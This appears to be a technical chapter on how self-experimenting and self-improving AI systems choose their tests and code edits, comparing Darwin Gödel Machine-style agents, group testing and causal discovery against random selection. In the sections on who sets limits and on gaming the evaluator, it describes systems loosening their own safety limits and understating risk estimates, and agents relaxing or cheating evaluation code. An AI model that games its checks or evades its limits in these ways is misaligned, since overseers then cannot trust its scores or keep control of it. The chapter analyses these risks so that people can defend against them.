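Several common methods try only actions that might turn out to be best, so they would never run a self-experiment known to be a poor way to serve users. Information-directed sampling can choose it if the result reveals enough about which other action is best. It can also choose a test that is useful only when repeated. In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, an agent can choose a familiar option that succeeds half the time or an unfamiliar one that succeeds either 75% or 25% of the time. If the chance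 that the unfamiliar option is the better one is below 25%, no single trial can change the agent's choice. A policy based on the knowledge gradient therefore never tries the unfamiliar option, while information-directed sampling sometimes does.

Counting only information about the best action also avoids a weakness of weighted sums. Russo and Van Roy describe a shop that can display all its products and let the customer choose, which is already the best policy. If the shop gave enough weight to learning the customer's full ranking, it would keep hiding the favourite products to find out which ones the customer would choose next. Step 3 of the procedure carries the same risk. Suppose a test of modules C and D costs 0.5 and provides 1 bit that affects no decision. The system will run this test if it values a bit at more than 0.5, and will run it before the copy test of A and B if that value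 is more than 3.5.

The theory assumes a fixed, known payoff function, an assumption that fails if a system edits its own evaluator. Its main results also assume bounded payoffs, and its long time horizon is a poor fit for a single decision about removing two modules. If we treat the cost of a test as its regret, the approximate test has a ratio of 0.5²/0.105 = 2.4 and the copy test has a ratio of 3²/0.469 = 19, so the system would rightly start with the approximate test, which has the lower ratio. If a safe live test with a cost of 2 were available, its ratio would be 8.5, and the system would still start with the approximate test, which would then be the wrong choice.

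*Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) extends the method to problems where the actions are causal interventions, which are closer to self-experiments. But the ratio has no safety limit, so a very harmful test could look worthwhile if it provided enough information. A self-model that overstates its uncertainty would have a similar effect by making tests look more informative than they are. A system using this method should apply it only to tests that have passed step 2.

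### Who sets the weights and limits

The operator should set the payoffs, the price of compute, the weight on general information and the safety limits. A system that maximises its expected total has a reason to loosen any limit it can edit, even if it makes no error and has no hostile goal. Among the plans in the first table, the best one allowed by a 1% limit that covers removal is worth 6. Raising the limit to 2% would allow the plan worth 6.52, a gain of 0.52 by the system's own calculation.

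A system that cannot change the risk limit can still get around it if it supplies the risk estimates. For example, it could get the live test approved by estimating the risk at 0.9% instead of 10%. Even an honest system will tend to approve tests whose risks it has underestimated, because low estimates are more likely to fall below the limit. A separate program should therefore estimate the risks and compare its estimates with how often the tests do harm. If tests with an estimated risk of at most 1% do harm in five out of 100 independent cases, the estimates are almost certainly too low.

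Checking the system after it has changed itself is a weaker safeguard. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by an adversary will ever violate the safety requirements. The same difficulty arises if the agent modified itself. Nayebi also shows that checking an agent's behavior over a limited period is feasible, so the operator could approve a modified system for that period and then check it again.

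The operator can mistakenly set a limit too strictly, and the system may have useful evidence of this. It could report that raising the limit on removal from 1% to 2% would gain 0.52 per pair of modules but double the permitted risk, then leave the decision to the operator.

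## How self-improving coding agents choose their next change

Some coding agents already run long series of experiments on their own code. In the systems described here, the language model stays the same and the agent edits its harness, the program around the model, for example by adding a better tool for editing files. The new version then attempts a set of benchmark tasks, and a selection rule based on the scores determines which version to modify or test next.

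This rule is an acquisition policy that optimizes for a higher score rather than for knowledge. An edit counts as a success even if the reason it raised the score is unknown, while a failed edit gets no credit just for showing exactly how the harness works.

Each round involves choosing which version to start from and what to change in it. A language model usually chooses the change, and a random edit has no clear definition. A random baseline for the rule that selects the starting version would be easy to set up, though, because the system can give every existing version the same chance of being chosen.

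### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical system that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system, the DGM, starts with one coding agent and keeps every later version that can still edit code in an archive. It picks the next version to modify with a probability proportional to this weight:

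w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of benchmark tasks the version solved, and n is the number of working versions the system has already made from it. For example, a version that solved 50% of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A version that solved 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to modify it as the first. Every version with less than a perfect score has some chance of being modified.

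Another language model reads the chosen version's log of a failed task and proposes one improvement, which the chosen version then writes into its own code. The new version first attempts 10 tasks, a rough test that keeps the system from fully testing broken versions. If it passes, it attempts 50 more, and on one benchmark the best versions attempt a further 140.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of issues from Python software projects, and Polyglot consists of 225 exercises in several programming languages. They compared the DGM with three simpler versions of it:

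| How the system works | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Uses the archive, but the starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The DGM did better than the greedy rule, which always modifies the best version. On Polyglot, three DGM runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, while the greedy rule scored 30.0%, well below the DGM's usual range. The greedy rule could not have followed the path to the best SWE-bench agent, because two versions along that path scored lower than their parents.

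The comparison did not include a random choice of parent, which would also spread changes over many versions. The DGM's advantage over the greedy rule may therefore come entirely from this spread, not from its particular selection weights. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, which helps explain why there were so few comparisons.

### Scoring a version by its descendants

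A version's own score may be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured this for the DGM and for SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent. The scores that guided those two systems had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with a version's long-term potential for improvement. Their own system, the HGM, estimates this potential from the version's clade, which is the version together with all its descendants:

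estimated potential = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

This estimate had correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot.

Suppose version P solved 6 of 10 tasks and its children solved 4 of 20, while version Q solved 4 of 10 and its children solved 13 of 20. P itself scored higher than Q, but the HGM would favour Q because Q's clade (Q and its children) solved 17 of 30 tasks, while P's solved 10 of 30.

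It doesn't always pick the version with the highest estimate, because an estimate based on a few tasks may be wrong. It uses Thompson sampling, a method that draws a plausible success rate for each version at random and picks the version with the highest draw. The draws come from a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a rate between 0 and 1:

draw for a version ~ Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures)

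P's draws come from Beta(11, 21), with a mean of 0.34, and Q's come from Beta(18, 14), with a mean of 0.56. Q's draw is higher more than 95% of the time. Suppose the system then creates an untested version, R. R's draws come from Beta(1, 1), which makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, so R's draw is higher than Q's 44% of the time. If R fails its first five tasks, its draws come from Beta(1, 6) and are higher than Q's only about 1% of the time. Thompson sampling therefore gives new versions a chance, but soon chooses them only rarely if they do badly.

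The HGM also multiplies both parameters of the Beta distribution by a factor that grows during the run. This brings the draws closer to their averages, so the system explores widely at first and later concentrates on the strongest clades.

The DGM puts every new version through a fixed set of tests, but the HGM tests one version on one task at a time, so it can abandon a version after a few failures and return to an older one. It chooses the final version by a cautious estimate of its success rate, a low percentile of the Beta distribution. A version that solved 3 of 3 tasks has a 5th percentile of 47%, while one that solved 50 of 60 has about 74%, so the HGM would choose the second.

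The HGM's best agent solved 34 of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for the DGM's and 30 (50.0%) for SICA's. Differences of two and four tasks are weak evidence that the HGM's agent is more accurate. The difference in computation is more impressive, as the DGM used 2.38 times as many CPU-hours as the HGM. But the DGM and SICA both favour versions with high scores, so this comparison doesn't show whether the HGM would beat choosing parents at random.

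Wang and colleagues define a version's potential by the best descendant it will produce, but the HGM estimates an average over the clade. A clade with one excellent version and nine bad ones would therefore get a low estimate. The HGM reduces this problem by testing strong versions more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine if it knew each version's true potential. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that only modifying an agent uses up the budget. It therefore leaves out the resources that testing uses and any harm done before the final agent is produced.

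### Comparing failures before making an edit

The DGM and the HGM base each edit on one failed attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the HGM's Thompson sampling but gives the agent more evidence about what to change. The MGM sometimes shows the agent its attempts at two different tasks, to help it find a weakness common to both. At other times, it shows the agent how a version from another lineage handled the same task.

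Suppose a failed task depends on features 1 to 5 of the harness, and one of them is faulty. An agent that picks one of the five at random has a 20% chance of finding the fault. Suppose a second failed task depends on features 4 to 8. If the same fault caused both failures, it must be in feature 4 or 5, and the chance rises to 50%. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming the comparison is sound. If the two failures had different causes, looking for a common one would mislead the agent.

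The MGM also gives extra weight to tasks that at least one version has failed. This is sensible because a task that every version is sure to solve gives no information about which version is better. However, it could make scores harder to compare, since later versions would tend to face harder tasks.

With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, the MGM raised the score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. The harness it produced also worked with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9%. Because the MGM chooses parents in the same way as the HGM, any advantage over the HGM would come from better-informed edits and the different choice of tasks. In simulations with equal budgets, the MGM did better than the HGM and the DGM whenever Liu and colleagues assumed that comparing attempts made a successful repair more likely. Because they assumed this advantage, the simulations estimate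 how much it would help without testing whether it exists. The simulations also didn't include a system that chose parents at random.

### Asking a judge before running the tests

Testing a new version usually takes much more computation than writing it. SIFT, the system described in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), therefore has a language model judge each new version by reading its code. The model compares the new version with up to ten of the strongest existing ones, without access to the benchmark tasks or the results.

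The judge's answers can contradict one another, so SIFT combines them with the Bradley–Terry model. This gives each version i a strength θᵢ such that:

probability that the judge prefers i to j = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

For example, a version with strength 3 would win 75% of its comparisons against a version with strength 1. SIFT ranks the versions by strength and separately by benchmark accuracy. It is more likely to modify a version that ranks highly on both lists, and less likely to modify one it has already modified many times. It doesn't have to wait for test results, because it temporarily gives an untested version its parent's accuracy.

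Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while testing a version on 50 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost $6. The judge is an approximate test in the sense used earlier. In one run, its rankings had a correlation of 0.68 with benchmark accuracy when it read the complete files, but only 0.40 when it read the starting code and a list of changes.

| System | Polyglot score with Qwen3-Coder-30B | Polyglot score with o3-mini |
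|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| SICA | 25.1% | – |
| DGM | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| HGM | 30.5% | – |
| SIFT without a judge | – | 29.8% |
| SIFT with its best judge | 32.0% | 35.1% |

SIFT's first run with the Qwen model scored 31.1% and took 224 CPU-hours, compared with 347 for HGM. The whole search cost $34. Three further runs with o3-mini scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, which makes it less likely that the result was luck. But most of the time SIFT saved came from writing and testing versions in parallel rather than from better selection.

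Fu and colleagues then tried TerminalBench, a set of long tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. The version the judge rated best solved 36.7% of the full benchmark, compared with 29.2% for the starting agent. The version with the highest accuracy during the same search solved only 28.1%. The judge had found from the code that one of this version's main additions, a program for checking its own answers, was off by default. A search without the judge ended with a version that solved 29.2%, the same as the starting agent. This is good evidence that the judge can detect things that a short test misses, although Fu and colleagues ran only one search for each condition.

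Fu and colleagues did not report a comparison with random selection, and even their search without a judge favoured accurate versions. The judges in the strongest runs were also more capable than the coding models, so the system was not relying only on its own judgement.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

The HGM gives every untested version the same Beta(1, 1) distribution, whatever its code looks like. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) instead tried to predict the value of an edit before running it. Each search began by testing 96 edits and fitting a linear formula to the results. The formula, a crude self-model, used the parent's score and eight numbers summarising the text of the edit. In each of 24 later rounds, the system proposed eight edits and tested the one with the highest predicted score.

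Darzi and colleagues compared it with two other selection rules, giving every rule the same number of test runs. They ran each search 12 times and scored the final versions on tasks that played no part in the search. HumanEval+ is a set of short programming problems:

| Rule | Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
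| Starting agent | 82.3% | 57.4% | 81.2% | 22.0% |
| Best of the first 96 edits | 85.1% | 60.6% | 82.8% | 24.2% |
| Parent's score only | 85.3% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 23.0% |
| HGM's rule | 86.5% | 64.0% | 85.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned formula | 86.6% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 28.4% |

The formula had the highest average in every column, but its lead over HGM's rule was small. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, it led by 1.92 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.87 to 4.70. HGM's rule also lacked one of its advantages here, because every new version had to be tested on the full set of search tasks instead of one task at a time.

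The comparison doesn't include random selection, but two of its results approximate it. The first is the best of the first 96 edits. No selection rule chose among those edits, so picking the best one amounts to a random search. HGM's rule beat it by 1.4 to 3.4 points, while the rule that used only the parent's score did no better on average. This isn't quite a fair test, because labelling the 96 edits used only about 70% of the budget, and the winner was chosen on just 16 tasks.

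The second is the first round after the formula was fitted. All eight edits then had the same parent, so the rule based on the parent's score gave them all the same rating and defaulted to the earliest, which is close to a random pick. The formula's pick scored higher in all four settings, by 1.7 to 3.0 points. With 12 runs per setting, no single gap is conclusive, but the consistency suggests that the formula could partly predict which edits work.

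Fitting the formula took 83% to 86% of the test runs, which left enough to test only 24 more versions, while HGM's rule tested 144 or 176. The formula still did at least as well, so in these searches, learning to predict the results was about as good a use of test runs as testing many more versions. In a longer search, fitting would take a smaller share of the test runs, as long as the formula stayed accurate while the agent changed.

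### When the agent can edit its own improvement procedure

The DGM can rewrite its coding tools but not the procedure that decides what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents. The tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

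The hyperagents showed no clear advantage on coding. Over five runs, their median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original DGM's. Their advantage was larger on other tasks. In predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, they reached 71%, while the original DGM, whose procedure was written for coding, had a median of 0%. A version of the DGM that the researchers adapted by hand reached 59%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the hyperagents' score. Some of the improvement was trivial, since the starting agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

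A more revealing experiment moved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The researchers held the meta agent fixed and let it create 50 new versions of the task agent:

| What they transferred from earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63 |

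Nearly all the benefit came from the improvement procedure. The transferred hyperagents scored 0 on the new task before they made any changes, so a rule based only on current scores would not have favored them. An edit to the improvement procedure helps only through later edits, so a one-step policy will undervalue it. But the benefit seems to be mostly faster improvement. In a separate comparison over 200 rounds, in which the procedure could keep changing, transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and new ones reached 0.61, not a significant difference.

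Some hyperagents also began to keep records of their own experiments, although nobody had designed the starting agent to do so. One noted that its 55th version was its most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers, that its 64th was better balanced, and that it should combine the two. It later recorded that the 66th version had gone too far, accepting 94% of papers while its accuracy fell to 52%. These notes work like an experience set combined with a rough self-model.

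Zhang and colleagues report only preliminary work on letting hyperagents edit the rule for choosing parents. They kept that rule and the tests fixed, partly for safety. Dream-RSI instead improves the exploration policy and leaves the coding agent unchanged. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), it does this by replaying simulations built from past discoveries, then uses the new policy in real searches.

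The same paper argues that if a system's models, data and feedback come from a fixed set of resources, one ordinary program with the same resources could simulate the whole process, including all the edits. Self-modification therefore can't let the system solve a problem that no such program could solve, even when the procedure is editable. This argument has little bearing on speed, which is what most developers care about.

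*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* argues that a system can keep its general guarantees of learning from limited data only if there is a fixed bound on how complex its later versions can become. Without that bound, an edit can raise the measured score while making the system worse at learning. At the extreme, a version could store the answer to every benchmark task, and its perfect score would not show how well it handles new tasks. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting the size of the agent's code and judging the final version on tasks that the search never used.

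### Gaming the evaluator

The best score in a search can be misleadingly high even when no agent cheats. If 80 versions each have a 30% chance of solving any task, and the system tests them all on 50 tasks, the best version will score about 45% by luck. This effect may explain part of the DGM's result on Polyglot, where the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Those 50 tasks do not seem to have been easier in general, because the starting agent scored 14.0% on them and 14.2% on the full benchmark.

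An agent can also raise its score by interfering with the test. Fu and colleagues found that the model that diagnosed failures in SIFT sometimes proposed relaxing the evaluation program, for example by allowing more time or more attempts. SIFT blocked these changes by restricting which files an agent could edit and rejecting any edit to the evaluation code. In the DGM's coding experiments, the model that suggested improvements could see the hidden tests for a failed task, which would have made it easy to write the answers into the agent. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign that this had happened.

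Monitoring of 1,601 automated research runs at Anthropic found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. Those agents were improving other models, so the figure doesn't measure how often self-modifying agents cheat, and it counts only the cheating that the monitoring caught. Still, if 2.4% of a self-improving agent's edits gamed the evaluator, a series of 80 independent edits would have an 86% chance of including at least one that did. The selection rule would then favour the version with that edit as the base for later edits, because its score would be inflated.

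### Which of the four considerations the rules score

All these rules score expected improvement, which is close to decision value when the only decision is which version to use at the end. They differ in how they estimate it and how they explore:

| System | Main sign of expected improvement | How the rule explores |
|---|---|---|
| DGM | The version's own score | Favours versions with few working children |
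| HGM | Results of the version and its descendants | Draws success rates at random, with more spread for versions with few tests |
| MGM | Same as the HGM | Same as the HGM, with extra weight for tasks that some version failed |
| SIFT | The judge's ranking and measured accuracy | Avoids versions that it has already modified often |

None of these systems calculates expected information gain. The HGM's uncertainty is about how often a clade succeeds, not how the harness works, so the system can improve a lot without learning why it improved. The MGM comes closest to learning about causes because it uses comparisons to narrow down what went wrong, but this affects the edit, not the choice of parent.

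These selection formulas also leave out cost, both of the experiments and of running the finished agent. People set the number of rounds or the total budget, and the systems save money by running cheap tests first. Zhang and colleagues report that the DGM's better agents generally cost more to run than the starting agent, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. An operator who cared about running costs would have to subtract them from the score.

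The safety measures are all separate from the selection rules. The DGM, SIFT and the hyperagents all ran in isolated environments, and the DGM and the hyperagents also had time limits and human oversight. An archive also helps, because each new version is a separate copy and the old one remains available. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it is running, so it doesn't keep development and use apart as these systems do.

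These precautions limit what a dangerous version can do during the search, but they don't make the system less likely to select one as a parent. Under the DGM's formula, a version that had learned to ignore its operator would be as likely to become a parent as a harmless one with the same score and the same number of working children.

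## Testing an acquisition policy against random selection

An acquisition policy is worth having only if it does better than random selection on the same budget. None of the coding-agent comparisons included a random choice of parent, and in Tomaszewski's Experiment B the informed rule lost. Researchers in other fields have compared informed and random selection many times, and the winner depends largely on which tests the experimenter is allowed to run and how they score the result.

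### Why random selection is hard to beat

Random selection samples from the whole space. If 5% of the allowed interventions are of one kind, 56 random draws have a 94% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁶) of including at least one of them. This holds whether there are 276 candidates or 50 million. If only one intervention in 1,000 is of that kind, the chance falls to about 5%.

A random sample also resembles any test set drawn uniformly from the same candidates, which is how Tomaszewski explained the informed rule's defeat.

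Random selection doesn't use the self-model, so errors in the self-model can't bias the choice of tests. It also takes almost no computation. A system with ten copies can run ten random tests at once, because no test depends on the result of another.

### One critical component among 1,024

Suppose exactly one of a system's 1,024 components is critical, and switching off any or all of the others changes nothing. If the system may switch off only one component at a time, it needs about 512 tests on average to find the critical one. No policy can do better without prior information, because each negative result rules out only one component.

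If the system may switch off groups of components, it can start by switching off half of them. If the behaviour changes, the critical component is in that half, and otherwise it is in the other. The system then switches off half of the remaining candidates, and repeats this until only one is left. Ten tests are enough for up to 1,024 components, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Ten tests fixed in advance do just as well as adaptive selection here. Each component gets a number from 0 to 1,023, written with ten binary digits. Test 1 switches off every component whose first digit is 1, test 2 switches off every component whose second digit is 1, and so on. If only tests 8 and 10 change the behaviour, the critical component is number 0000000101, which is 5.

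Even random groups work well. Suppose each test switches off each component independently with probability one half. The system can confuse another component with the critical one only if both were off in exactly the same tests. After 17 tests, the chance that any of the other 1,023 components matches the critical one is at most 1,023/2¹⁷, or about 0.8%.

| Allowed tests | How the system picks them | Tests needed |
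|---|---|---|
| Single components | By any rule, including at random | About 512 on average |
| Groups | By halving, using each result | 10 |
| Groups | By binary digits, fixed in advance | 10 |
| Groups | At random, fixed in advance | 17 for a 99% chance of success |

The saving therefore comes from the joint tests rather than from adapting each choice to earlier results. The first test of a single component provides 0.011 bits of information, while a test of half the components provides 1 bit. A designer who improves the acquisition policy but not the list of allowed tests may be working on the wrong problem.

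The example assumes that all the other components are neutral, both alone and together, which does not hold in real networks. In Tomaszewski's network, 14 of the 24 components have some effect when switched off alone: three critical ones, six in synergistic pairs, two with standby copies and three weak ones. Any group of 12 must include at least two of these, so switching off half the network would always change the behaviour, and a yes-or-no test for a change would provide 0 bits. Redundant pairs are a further problem because switching off a group that contains both members can change the behaviour even though switching off either one alone does not.

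### When adapting helps in theory

Statisticians call this kind of search group testing. Robert Dorfman founded the subject in 1943, when he proposed pooling soldiers' blood samples to screen for syphilis (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, *Group Testing*, 2019).

Random designs fixed in advance need about as few tests as the best adaptive ones if a small chance of error is acceptable and fewer than roughly n^0.4 of the n items matter. For 1,024 items, that limit is about 16, though the theory concerns very large n and is only a rough guide here.

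Adapting saves many more tests when the system has to be certain of finding every critical component. *Optimal group testing* (2019) reports that the number of tests in a fixed design must then grow at least with the square of the number of critical components, until it reaches one test per component. With 32 critical components out of 1,024, the square is 1,024, so a fixed design may save nothing over testing each component separately. An adaptive design can come close to the minimum of about 200 tests set by the number of possible answers.

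The theory also shows when group tests stop helping. If a constant share of a large number of components matters, however small the share, no design fixed in advance beats testing them one at a time. Adaptive group testing can still reduce the number of tests, but only if the share is below about 38%. In Tomaszewski's network the share is 58%, so starting with all 24 single tests was sensible by this standard.

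These results concern tests that answer yes or no. For graded results, suppose that n unknown quantities are mostly zero, such as the effects of turning each component down slightly. Each measurement gives a weighted sum of these quantities plus noise. Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, compared random weights with weights that may depend on earlier results. If k of the quantities are not zero, the noise has variance σ² and there are m measurements, then for large k the average squared error per quantity is:

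random weights: at most C × (k/m) × log(n) × σ²

any adaptive policy, in the worst case: at least (1/7) × (k/m) × σ²

Here C is a constant. Apart from constants, adapting can therefore remove only the logarithm. In the hardest cases, the effects are so weak that finding them uses up all the measurements. The gain would be much larger if the system could always find the nonzero quantities with half its measurements and use the other half to measure only those. The error would then be (2k/n) × (k/m) × σ², which for 10 nonzero quantities among 1,024 is about 50 times smaller than (k/m) × σ².

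By contrast, a policy can find strong effects early and concentrate on them. Davenport and Arias-Castro (2012), in *Compressive Binary Search*, prove that when measurements are noisy, repeated halving locates a single nonzero quantity better than any fixed design. The ten fixed tests in the 1,024-component example matched halving partly because they had no noise.

In both papers, the experimenter can choose any weights, but a self-experimenting system may be limited to a list of permitted tests. *Constrained adaptive sensing* (2015) shows that adapting helps far less with some lists than it would with a free choice, though with others it still helps substantially.

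### Random interventions on causal graphs

Random joint tests do even better at finding the direction of influence in causal discovery, which means learning which variables directly affect which others. Passive data can show that two variables are connected but often not which one affects the other. Changing a group of variables reveals the direction of every connection between that group and the rest.

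Groups based on binary digits settle all the causal directions among 1,024 variables in 10 experiments, and no fixed list of experiments can guarantee fewer. Hu, Li and Vetta proved in *Randomized Experimental Design for Causal Graph Discovery* that random groups reduce the expected number of experiments for n variables to the order of log log n, even for the hardest graphs.

The proof is easiest to follow when every pair of variables is connected. The variables can then be lined up from first cause to last effect. Picking a random half of them breaks the line into runs of picked and unpicked variables, like runs of heads and tails. The experiment reveals the order of any two variables in different runs, either directly or through a third variable between them. Among 1,024 variables, the longest run will have about 10 members, which four binary digits are enough to tell apart. The system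 therefore needs about four more experiments, one for each digit, and can finish in about five instead of 10. On random graphs, the expected number of experiments doesn't grow with the number of variables. In simulations with 15,000 variables, one or two experiments were typically enough.

This advantage also depends on large groups. *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (2015) proves that if all n variables are connected to one another and each experiment may change at most k of them, at least n/(2k) experiments are necessary. With 1,024 variables and at most two changed per experiment, that is 256 experiments. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) shows that when each experiment changes a single variable picked at random, the expected share of wrongly directed connections falls towards zero as dense random graphs get larger, but it gives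 no such guarantee for sparse graphs.

Hu and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes and that the data reveal every dependence correctly. Their problem also differs from self-experiments on an ordinary feedforward network, where the wiring already shows the direction of influence and the system needs to learn how strong the effects are and how they interact. The result therefore supports including larger joint tests in the allowed set, but it doesn't predict how many tests a self-model needs.

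### Comparisons in causal discovery

A policy can do much better than random selection when one variable matters far more than the others. Elrefaey and Pan (2025), in *From Observation to Orientation*, tested a policy that picks the variables expected to settle the largest number of unresolved connections. They compared it with picking the same number of variables at random, on simulated graphs and nine benchmark networks. In every setting, the median number of rounds with the informed policy was no higher than with random selection.

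The number of rounds saved varied greatly between networks. In one network of 109 variables, a single hub connects to 106 of the others. When each round changed one variable, the informed policy saved a median of more than 40 rounds on this network. A random policy that never repeated a variable would take 55 rounds on average to reach the hub. On the largest network, with 724 variables, the median saving was almost zero because passive data had already determined many of the directions and standard rules could infer others. In the benchmark networks, random selection also came closer to the informed policy when each round could change several variables. These simulations assumed error-free results and ignored the cost of interventions.

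Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, report a larger advantage for a policy that learns from experience. They gave a small language model the correct causal graph and trained it to choose interventions that improve estimates of the equations linking the variables. The errors below are total squared errors:

| Policy | 5 variables, median error | 30 variables, best mean error during the run | 30 variables, final mean error |
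|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.61 | 1.95 | 4.13 |
| Expected information gain | 1.99 | – | – |
| Most uncertain variable first | 2.10 | 5.80 | 5.86 |
| Random selection | 2.21 | 5.80 | 5.85 |

Choosing by expected information gain was only slightly better than choosing at random, and choosing the most uncertain variable made almost no difference. ACE did much better on five variables. On 30 variables, it was run only three times and its final error had a standard deviation of 3.61, so its final advantage could easily be due to chance.

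The budgets were also not quite equal. At every step, ACE tried four candidate interventions on the real system before choosing one, and these trials didn't count towards its budget. Cooper and Velasquez reply that the other policies had stopped improving, so extra tests would not have helped them. But a good learner usually keeps improving with more random data, so such an early plateau may mean that the training method was limiting the learner. Cooper and Velasquez also found that trying random candidates in the same way gave a mean error of 2.10, so the extra trials alone don't explain ACE's result. ACE also took about 22 minutes per step on a data-centre processor.

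An informed policy can do worse than random selection. ACE's scoring rule included a small reward for variety. In another test, without that reward, the policy kept returning to a single variable and its mean error rose to 2.82, compared with 2.17 for random selection.

In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), Deb, Shah and Krishnan tested language-model agents on graphs with four to seven variables. On a score where 100% means finding every directed connection and no false ones, a classical method that intervened on the variable with the most unresolved connections scored 42.7%. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (since replaced by newer models), scored 31.7%. It scored 36.1% when it ran no interventions, so the experiments seem to have helped it little.

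The benchmark's random baseline guessed a graph without running experiments or looking at any data. It scored 23.6%, and 16.9% on graphs with fewer connections. These scores therefore measure how well an agent could do by luck, not whether it chose interventions better than chance. A fair test of an acquisition policy needs a baseline that runs random experiments and analyses the results in the same way as the agent.

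### Comparisons in robotics and machine learning

*Nine Trials to Recover* (Zhang, 2026) compared an informed method with random selection in simulated soft robots. Each robot lost a fifth of its actuators and had nine trials to find a better way of moving. The informed method started with three random variations on the old gait. It then fitted a Gaussian process to the results and used expected improvement to choose the other six trials.

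Zhang tested it on 75 new bodies, with two patterns of damage each, and scored each body by its worse result. The informed method beat random search by an average of 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42), or about three body-block widths of distance. It did better on 59 bodies and worse on 14. It improved the damaged gait under both patterns for 69 bodies, compared with 27 for random search.

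Most of this advantage appeared after the third trial, when earlier results began to guide the choice. Tomaszewski's informed rule never used its results in this way. The advantage was not universal, since the informed method was not the best in a separate test on an obstacle course.

Informed search has also done well at tuning machine-learning models. In 2020, Ryan Turner and colleagues ran a challenge in which entrants submitted programs that had to tune models on hidden problems without human help. They reported that informed search clearly beat random search. As with the robots, the aim was to find one good setting. Similar settings tend to perform similarly, so each result helps to predict others.

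The evidence is weaker in active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label for it. In 2022, Prateek Munjal and colleagues found that the usual methods gave inconsistent improvements over random selection, and little or none when the training included strong measures against overfitting. Guy Hacohen, Avihu Dekel and Daphna Weinshall found in the same year that it was better to choose typical examples when the budget allowed few labels, and that unusual ones became more useful as the number of labels grew. One likely reason is that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty are unreliable when it has been trained on very little data.

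### What separates wins from losses

Informed selection tends to outperform random selection when the aim is to find one good option, or when progress depends on a few unusual components that random draws would take a long time to reach. It also helps if each result can be used to predict many others. The 2006 robot's informed policy benefited from this because every movement gave information about the same body.

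Random selection does about as well as an acquisition policy when almost any test would settle the question, as in the network of 724 variables. It can do better when the score is an average over many ordinary cases, as in Experiment B, or when the self-model is too poor to guide the choice. A system could therefore do best by choosing tests at random at first and using the policy once its self-model improves.

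A policy can also improve one score while worsening another. Suppose 6 of 276 pairs interact, with an average error of 0.05, and the other 270 have an average error of 0.015. The overall average is 0.0158. A new policy that halves the error on the interacting pairs but raises it by 5% on the others has an overall average of 0.0160. It looks slightly worse by that average, although it predicts backups far better.

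### A fair test

A test of an acquisition policy against random selection could follow these steps:

1. Before running anything, write down the main score, the budgets and what will count as success.
2. Develop the policy on one set of systems and random seeds, and test it on another. Run both policies on every test system.
3. Give both policies the same allowed tests, safety limit, starting results and type of self-model.
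4. Compare them at several budgets within each run, such as after 4, 8, 14, 28 and 56 tests. A policy that plans for a known budget needs a separate run for each.
5. Set aside the same held-out interventions for both policies, and don't let either policy test them.
6. Score interacting cases separately from ordinary ones.
7. Have the system use each self-model to make real decisions, and measure the regret.
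8. Charge each policy for all its tests and computation, and report any harm.

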